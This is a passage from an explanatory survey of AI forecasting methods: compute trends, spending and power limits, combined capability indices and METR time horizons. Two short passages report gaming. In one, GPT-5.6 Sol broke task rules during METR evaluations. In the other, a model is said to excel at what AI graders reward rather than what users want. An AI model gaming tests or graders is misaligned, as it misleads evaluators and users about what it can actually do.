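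Besides this baseline, the comparison should include at least one curve with a floor and one with a bend. A bend is easier to defend if the forecaster can name a cause for it independently of the scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares candidate curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. On three of its four measures of capability, progress sped up, and the best model used one line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another for earlier models. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. A bend on one measure therefore does not justify adding one to every forecast.

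The width of the range should come from the misses in the backtest. The scatter of points around the fitted curve understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out the chance that the curve has the wrong shape. Misses in an error rate are easiest to compare as ratios. The forecast from May 2022 was too low by a factor of 1.22 after 19 months, or about 14% a year, the worst yearly rate in the table.

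Fitting the whole eight-year record, from 21.4% to 8.9%, gives a halving time of 6.3 years and a projected error rate of 6.4% for the end of 2026. Over the three test years, misses at the worst rate would amount to a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the range is 4.4% to 9.4%. The actual 8.9% is near the top of that range. For the end of 2033, the same method gives 3.0%, with a range from 0.8% to 10.7%. Since a record can't get worse, that range covers everything from no progress to the removal of nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The trend alone can support little more than that over ten years, and narrowing the range takes other evidence, such as an audit of the labels.

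The same check on the loss data would have given some warning of 2026. Before the break, loss fell by an average of 0.022 a year, but very unevenly. If GPT-3.5 dates from its first version in March 2022, loss fell by 0.08 in the year to GPT-4. If it dates from the launch of ChatGPT that November, the same fall took under four months, faster than anything in the 2026 fit. A range based on the fastest stretch of the record would have included at least half of the later acceleration, and possibly all of it.

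## Projecting computing power, money and data over ten years

A scaling law predicts a score from compute, but the forecaster still has to estimate how much compute will be available. If compute doubles every six months, it doubles 20 times in ten years and grows about a million-fold. If it doubles every nine months, it doubles only 13.3 times and grows about 10,000-fold.

### Published growth rates

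OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) compared the training compute of well-known results and found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. That is a doubling every 3.4 months. Lyzhov (2021) argued in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled data on 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020.

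| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time | Growth if it lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | well-known large runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 40 billion-fold |
| Lyzhov | largest runs, 2018–2021 | over 3 years | under 10-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | all milestone systems, 2010–2022 | about 6 months | 1 million-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | flagship models only, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 4,400-fold |
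| Epoch AI | leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 10 million-fold |

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different years and different kinds of model. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to roughly the same years as OpenAI's, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. Measurement error explains little of the spread. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error at one end of its series would only change its doubling time from 3.4 months to 3.7.

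From late 2015, starting with the Go program AlphaGo, companies trained a few flagship models with roughly a hundred times the compute of ordinary ones. A trend line that runs from earlier ordinary models to later flagships overstates the growth rate, because it includes this single jump. Compute that doubles every 5.7 months doubles 11 times in the 63 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero. A hundredfold jump equals another 6.6 doublings, which brings the apparent doubling time down to 3.6 months. The jump also explains why compute then stayed nearly flat for years. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used so much compute that GPT-3, in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much. Sevilla and colleagues favour this explanation, although they first picked out the flagships by eye and are not confident that these models form a separate group.

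In a rough backtest from GPT-3 to Grok 4, a six-month doubling time held up best. Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so training compute rose about 1,600-fold in 62 months. Starting from GPT-3, a six-month doubling time predicts 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to Epoch's figure. The 3.4-month doubling time overshoots that figure by a factor of about 200, and the 9.9-month doubling time for flagships undershoots it by a factor of 20.

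The last of these misses is the most awkward, because a forecaster in 2022 who cared about the largest models would naturally have used the trend fitted to them. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slower growth in this trend might be noise, since the trend was fitted to 16 models. They also suggested temporary causes, such as the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022.

### A single run and the world's chips

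The world's total computing capacity has grown more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold rise in 2023. Computing power is usually measured in H100 equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

Installed capacity builds up from sales. If sales grow at a steady rate, capacity eventually grows at the same rate. After a sudden surge in sales, capacity grows faster for a while, because the existing stock is small compared with the new sales. This probably explains why Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while its *Data Insights* now reports 2.6-fold growth over a year.

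Training compute can grow faster than the world's computing capacity only if each run takes a larger share of that capacity. At the end of 2025 about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If real work achieves a third of that, as OpenAI assumed for its 2018 estimates, those chips could do about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. Training Grok 4 took 0.3% of that. If training compute grew 5-fold a year and capacity grew 2.5-fold, the share would double every year. After ten years a single run would need three times the world's capacity, so the two trends cannot both last a decade.

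The leading laboratories would run out of computing capacity to expand into well before then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of operating capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If the two companies start from 20% and grow at that pace while world capacity grows threefold a year, they would use all of it by mid-2031. If capacity grows only 2.6-fold a year, they would use all of it by late 2029. After that, they could grow no faster than chip production.

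### When each limit would bind

The table extends current growth rates until each input reaches a threshold. For outside finance and power, that threshold is a tenth of the world's total. This figure is arbitrary, but doubling either threshold delays the date at which it is reached by only about 14 to 16 months.

| Limit | Latest level | Yearly growth | Threshold | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
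| Companies' own cash | $557 billion spent in nine months of 2026 | spending 70%, cash flow 23% | spending exceeds cash flow | 2026 |
| Outside finance | almost 1% of world output | 70% | 10% of world output | 2031 |
| Chips and memory | demand already above supply | 2.5-fold | shortage | 2026 |
| Electric power | over 10 gigawatts | 1.8-fold | 10% of world generation | 2031 |
| Text | about 40 trillion tokens for one run | 2.2-fold | 300 trillion tokens | about 2028 |
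| Images | 5.4 billion for one network | 4% | unknown | probably not by 2036 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and the chips in them, was growing 70% a year, and the cash from their operations was growing 23%. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash in the third quarter. It did so, reaching $230.4 billion that quarter, $31.8 billion more than operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Over the first nine months the five companies spent $556.9 billion against $542.9 billion of operating cash. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that this was the first such shortfall since 2011.

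The trends for individual companies were less accurate. They projected that free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists both companies as negative by the third quarter of 2026.

Further growth therefore depends on investors. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the same five companies had raised $255 billion in shares and debt by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Investors may be losing patience. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) describes how Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, and 52% of fund managers surveyed in November expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. But Google alone has committed to $924 billion of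 future purchases, and Fitzgerald thinks four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars on capex in 2027. Slower growth looks more likely than a sudden collapse in spending. Growth of 70% a year cannot last, because over ten years it would multiply spending 200-fold, turning a trillion dollars a year into about twice the world's current annual output.

**Electric power.** The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Power grows more slowly than computing because chips become more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity has doubled every ten. Computing per watt therefore doubles about every 23 months, as implied by these rates.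 With total computing capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, power demand would grow 1.8-fold. The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average, so at that rate AI would use a tenth of that in 2031 and all of it by about 2035.

Local grids could cause trouble much sooner, since a data centre needs its power in one place. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so some of the plans for early 2028 are already known. The largest site now has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing bigger opens first, the computing power of the largest site will have been doubling about every 11 months, instead of every seven.

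**Chips and memory** are already scarce. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May. Samsung expects the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Such a shortage slows growth without stopping it, and suppliers can respond quickly. For example, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom ships doubled in one quarter of 2026. Epoch AI sees signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

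The text needed to train a model grows with the square root of compute at the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used, about 20 tokens per parameter. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens, and that amount would grow 2.2-fold a year. Nobody knows exactly how much usable text exists. If there are 300 trillion tokens, one run would need them all by about 2028, and having ten times as much text would delay that by less than three years. These dates are probably too early, because developers can reuse text and reinforcement learning uses practice problems instead of web pages.

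The supply of images is less of a constraint. Training sets doubled about every six and a half months between ResNets and CoCa. The Perception Encoder used 5.4 billion pictures in 2025, compared with about 200 billion if that pace had continued. Developers seem to have gained more from choosing and captioning pictures than from collecting more of them, and video remains another large source.

### A projection that respects the limits

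Projecting money and chips separately helps because their limits differ. Since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power every year. Combined with 70% annual growth in spending, that gives a growth factor of 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. The table shows how much computing power companies would buy in 2036, relative to 2026, if either factor slowed. The second column assumes that chips improve by about 30% a year, Epoch AI's figure for the longer run.

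| Spending | Chips improve 49% a year | Chips improve 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year throughout | 11,000-fold | 2,800-fold |
| Grows 70% for three years, then 5% | 370-fold | 95-fold |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 54-fold | 14-fold |

The first row continues the nine-month doubling for a decade, which would take an economy transformed by AI to pay for. The middle row seems a more sensible central case. The largest training run could grow faster than chip sales until about 2029 by using a bigger share of the chips sold. If it grew fivefold a year for three more years, then 2.5-fold a year for seven, it would be 76,000 times larger by 2036. If spending went flat in 2029, the largest run would grow about 2,000-fold. Both figures are far below the ten-million-fold rise projected by extending the training compute trend alone. Better methods would bring further gains.

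### A forecast from 2020

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, projected that effective compute would grow between 800,000-fold and 130 million-fold in the decade to 2030. It reached this range by multiplying growth in budgets, hardware and algorithms.

| Factor | Forecast for 2020–2030 | The same, per year | Measured per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | 1,000 to 10,000-fold | 2.0 to 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold since 2020 |
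| Hardware | 8 to 13-fold | 1.2 to 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold since 2023 |
| Algorithms | 100 to 1,000-fold | 1.6 to 2.0-fold | 1.6 to 2.8-fold in most studies |

So far the forecast has been too low on money and hardware. It predicted that the two together would raise training compute 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year, but training compute rose 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The forecast could still prove correct if growth slows. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year after Grok 4, it would reach the top of the predicted range in spring 2030, or two years earlier if it grows fivefold a year.

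The post also miscalculated its budget multiplier. It expected the largest runs to cost $1 billion to $10 billion by 2030 and put GPT-3 at $4.6 million, which is a rise of 220-fold to 2,200-fold rather than the 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold it stated, so the dollar figures are the better test. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips gives a little under $2 per H100-hour. At that price, Grok 4's training run cost roughly $0.8 billion. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the largest run will pass $10 billion in 2027.

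The author was right to reject the 3.4-month trend, which would have required runs costing $100 billion or more by 2025. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) had already raised the problem of cost within weeks of OpenAI's analysis. But the post used Alphabet's research budget to estimate what a company could afford, and that turned out to be much too low. It extrapolated the budget to just under $60 billion a year by 2030, while Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

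Commenters objected that speeding up a solved task such as AlexNet's is weak evidence about progress on unsolved ones, and the author later added a note expressing lower confidence in algorithmic progress. Later studies suggest that this part of the forecast needed the lowered confidence least.

### The argument that the gains could not be repeated

In 2022 some researchers drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared AI to a novice weightlifter, whose fast early gains come from learning the exercises and can't be repeated. The transformer, the software for splitting a model across many chips and the basic methods of learning without labels all existed by 2018. After that, researchers mostly applied the same design to one field after another, with far more money.

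That increase was possible only because budgets had started so low. The largest runs cost around $10 million by 2022, and another thousandfold rise would bring them to $10 billion, for products that earned little. Hardware had also made a one-time gain when neural networks moved to graphics chips, which were already fast after decades of progress, and Nvidia then adapted the chips to neural networks. Once both sources of growth were used up, progress would again have to wait for new ideas. The largest runs had hardly grown between 2018 and 2021, which gave this argument some support.

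The best reply was that if larger models were useful enough to sell, the revenue could pay for still larger ones, and automating expensive human work could justify very large spending. Another was that if so few new ideas had produced so much progress, one more might be enough for several more years of gains. Critics also pointed out that research was continuing, so the next method might already exist by the time scaling reached its limit.

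Spending grew as the critics had predicted. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta put more than $1.1 trillion into AI infrastructure between 2023 and June 2026, according to Financial Times figures in The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is the feedback the critics had described. Grok 4 took 200 times the compute of PaLM, one of the largest models when the sceptics were writing. Reasoning models, a new idea, also gave companies another use for computing power.

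The sceptics underestimated the limit on the cost of a training run by a factor of at least 80. Their argument that such a limit exists is stronger now, because costs are no longer rising from a small base. Another thousandfold rise from Grok 4's cost would mean $800 billion for one training run, more than the $720 billion to $740 billion that the four largest spenders plan for everything they build in 2026.

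## Trends that outlast single benchmarks: combined indices and task length

Models get close to the maximum score on most benchmarks within a few years, so a ten-year projection needs a scale that can add new tests when the old ones become too easy. Forecasters mostly use two such scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. METR's time horizon is based on how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks a model can complete.

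### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Chess ratings can compare two players who have never met, because both have played some of the same opponents. Epoch AI uses the same idea for its index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that each model has one capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

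As before, σ turns log-odds into a probability, so the log-odds of the score equal α × (C − D). A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is high if scores rise sharply over a narrow range of capability, and low if the benchmark mixes easy questions with very hard ones.

Take two invented tests and four invented models:

| Model | Test A | Test B | Capability |
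|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| S | not tested | 88% | 3 |

To fix the scale's zero and unit, we set test A's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Capability is then the log-odds of the score on A, which gives −1, 1 and 2 for P, Q and R. On test B, Q and R have log-odds of −2 and 0. They are two units apart in log-odds but one apart in capability, so B's slope is 2. R scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty equals R's capability, which is 2. Model S has log-odds of 2 on B, and solving 2 = 2 × (C − 2) gives it a capability of C = 3. This puts P and S four units apart, even though they were never scored on the same test. The calculation needs both Q and R because scores from a single shared model could not determine both B's slope and its difficulty.

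Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that best fit all 1,324 scores at once. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and sets the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

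### The slope, and the break in 2024

Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 to 16 points on the published scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors it.

The trend may not be a single straight line. When Ho and colleagues allowed one bend, they found it at about April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year. Over ten years, those two slopes lead to capabilities 3.4 units apart, which is more than GPT-5's score of 2.65 on the original scale. The statistical case for the bend is not strong. The slope increased 1.95-fold, just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues had decided to require before counting a change as an acceleration. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data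 that had none.

If the bend is real, reasoning models are the obvious explanation, since every model that advanced the record after October 2024 was one, although the fitted bend comes several months before the first of them. Another explanation is that companies were scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base, which took little compute at first. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

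More recently, debate has focused on AI speeding up its own development. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's in-house capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

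Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the acceleration shows clearly only when unreleased models are included. METR had access to the unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the attribution. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

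The faster slope seems established for one company over one year. Whether it lasts depends on the cause. A one-time boost from a new training method should fade, while a feedback loop in which better models speed up research could continue or strengthen.

### Timing tasks on people

An index score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues chose a unit that people could interpret, the time a task takes a person. Richard Ngo had proposed this idea earlier.

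They assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes about three seconds. One of the long ones asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, and a task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful ones. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the time. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

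probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. If β were 0.86, a value chosen here for illustration, o3 would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks, 64% of 55-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would then be a fifth of its 50% horizon, a ratio typical of the measured models.

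The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of tasks near its own horizon, always fails on another third and is inconsistent on the rest.

The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises all the estimates together.

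### Revisions and the latest measurements

In January 2026 METR replaced some flawed tasks and expanded the set to 228. The doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) show how much depends on the tasks and the starting year:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

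(The first row of the new series uses the old estimates for models before 2023.) Changing the tasks lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models were the same. The long-run figure stayed about the same, but the recent pace looked much faster.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, when the fit since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days:

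| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
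| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% and on or slightly below it at 80%. A claim that progress has sped up should therefore hold at both levels before a forecaster relies on it.

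### Two doubling times, and a backtest

Start from Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. Reaching it takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, which is 786 days at the original rate and 490 at the latest one. The same steps give the other dates:

| Milestone | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
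| One working month, 50% success | April 2028 | June 2027 |
| One working month, 80% success | February 2030 | August 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | April 2030 | September 2028 |
| Ten working years, 50% success | February 2032 | November 2029 |

The gap between the columns grows from ten months to more than two years. The starting point adds about as much uncertainty, because the interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.5 doublings, which take 15 months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

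After ten years, the slower rate gives a time horizon of about 1,200 working years and the faster rate about two million. Nobody can time a person on a task that long, and most projects of that size consist of pieces that a team can do in parallel, which METR does not count as one long task. The time horizon is therefore useful for projecting perhaps three to six years ahead. For the rest of the decade, the projected tasks are too long for the measure to apply.

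Models released before 2024 allow a backtest, though only in hindsight, since METR introduced the measure in 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019. GPT-4, in March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old tasks and 3.5 minutes on the new ones. An exponential trend through those two models projects a horizon of 1.6 to 3.3 hours for February 2026. The measured horizon was 12 hours, four to eight times longer. Extending ImageNet's trend over the same years, by contrast, greatly overestimated progress.

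Forecasters who knew the measure well also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who works at METR explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was already at about that level in April.

### Visual tasks and computer use

Nearly all of METR's tasks are text and code. METR applied the method to other benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, science questions and mathematics contests, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model navigates a screen by looking at it, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR cautions that the result for any one benchmark is noisy.

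Task horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. If the two rates stay equal, the delay stays constant, and a forecaster can add two years to the software dates. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate a horizon grows only 64-fold in ten years, so the fast trend in software does not carry over to every task that depends on vision.

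Later results on computer use are consistent with continued growth, but they don't measure it in the same unit. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that in 2025 the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks on which people scored about 73% and typically took 112 seconds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OSWorld 2.0 is a different test, and the roughly 40 minutes Astra spends on each task is the model's time, not a person's, so neither the score nor the time converts directly into a horizon.

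The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, includes a lot of visual work, such as 3D models, architecture, graphic design and video. People judge whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. That is a large gain, about 2.0 in log-odds, but the agent still fails about five projects in six. The index also covers audio, data analysis and web applications, so its overall score doesn't measure visual work separately.

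Task length may also be a poor measure of difficulty in vision. Reading a clock takes a person a second or two, but models still get it wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as exceptions to the general link between length and difficulty. A projection for visual work needs its own tasks, with measurements of how long people take to do them. Even then, a logistic curve relating success to task length may fit badly.

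The combined index does not fill this gap either, because two models with the same overall score can differ a lot at vision. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the one with images. They cite a further analysis of much the same data, which found that the second pattern, after general capability, was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four scores, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models.

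### Uneven steps and scarce long tasks

A steady doubling time means steady progress only if each doubling is about equally hard. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

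This may explain some of the acceleration of 2024. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes that May, and o1 had one of about 40 minutes that December. The best models crossed most of the flat stretch in those seven months, and growth did not slow afterward. The horizon went from two hours with o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 ten months later, doubling about every 115 days.

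*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes a broader objection that applies to both measures. Benchmarks can rank models, but they can't say how much better one is than another, so questions about speed or acceleration have no fixed answer. Stretching one part of a scale leaves every ranking alone and can turn a straight line into a curve. The reply in Ho and colleagues' work is that their scale predicts something outside itself. A formula relating it to METR's horizons,

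horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas individual benchmarks with enough data typically account for about 62%. By this formula, 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, a doubling about every four months. The agreement makes it less likely that either trend is an accident of one set of tests. It doesn't make them independent, since both come from the same models and both lean towards problems that a computer can mark.

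The shortage of long tasks is the more immediate problem. METR's set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the set provides little evidence for an upper limit on its time horizon. Lee quotes David Rein of METR warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

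Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

Cheating makes measurements of task length less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model broke the rules on many tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, so how cheating is scored could alone move a projected date by more than a year and a half at the current pace.

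### Scores and real work

A high score on a combined index does not guarantee that a model is easy to work with. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ties with Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, unless Fable runs at its maximum setting. Yet most user feedback on Astra was negative. Zvi describes it as very good at whatever an AI grader will reward but poor at working out what the user wanted.

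If companies increasingly train models on tasks that can be graded automatically, a combined index will rise faster than usefulness, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't correct it. This would hold even if, as one reply goes, an average over many benchmarks was never meant to predict how people would find a model in daily work, and user feedback is a rough measure of ability.

METR has found a similar gap in software. According to a March 2026 result in its *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's automatic tests.

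Naam compares the horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. After Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on the index and METR's results are 41 and 33 times longer.

Much of this gap probably comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's timed workers start a task without prior context, like a new hire, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. In an experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. Dividing 33 by those figures leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times, which messier goals and stricter judges could explain.

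If the gap stays constant, it only delays the dates. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 21 months at the latest rate. Kwa and colleagues' results support a constant gap, since models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones but improved at similar rates on both. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend. His evidence covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI changed its method during that time. Still, a slower growth rate would matter far more over ten years than any fixed delay.

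## Turning growth in computing power into dates for advanced AI

Some forecasters estimate how much computing power it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, then project when a developer could afford that much. A combined index or a time horizon doesn't give a date for such AI, because neither has an obvious threshold for when AI could have that effect.

### Biological anchors

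The best-known model of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked when the compute to train "transformative AI" might become affordable. She defined transformative AI as an AI model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The first step is to estimate the compute required with the methods of 2020. Since the human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, Cotra used it as a guide. For a neural network of about the brain's power, her formula amounts to

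training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the horizon length, the number of such seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. N is the number of changes tested this way, which grows with the number of parameters.

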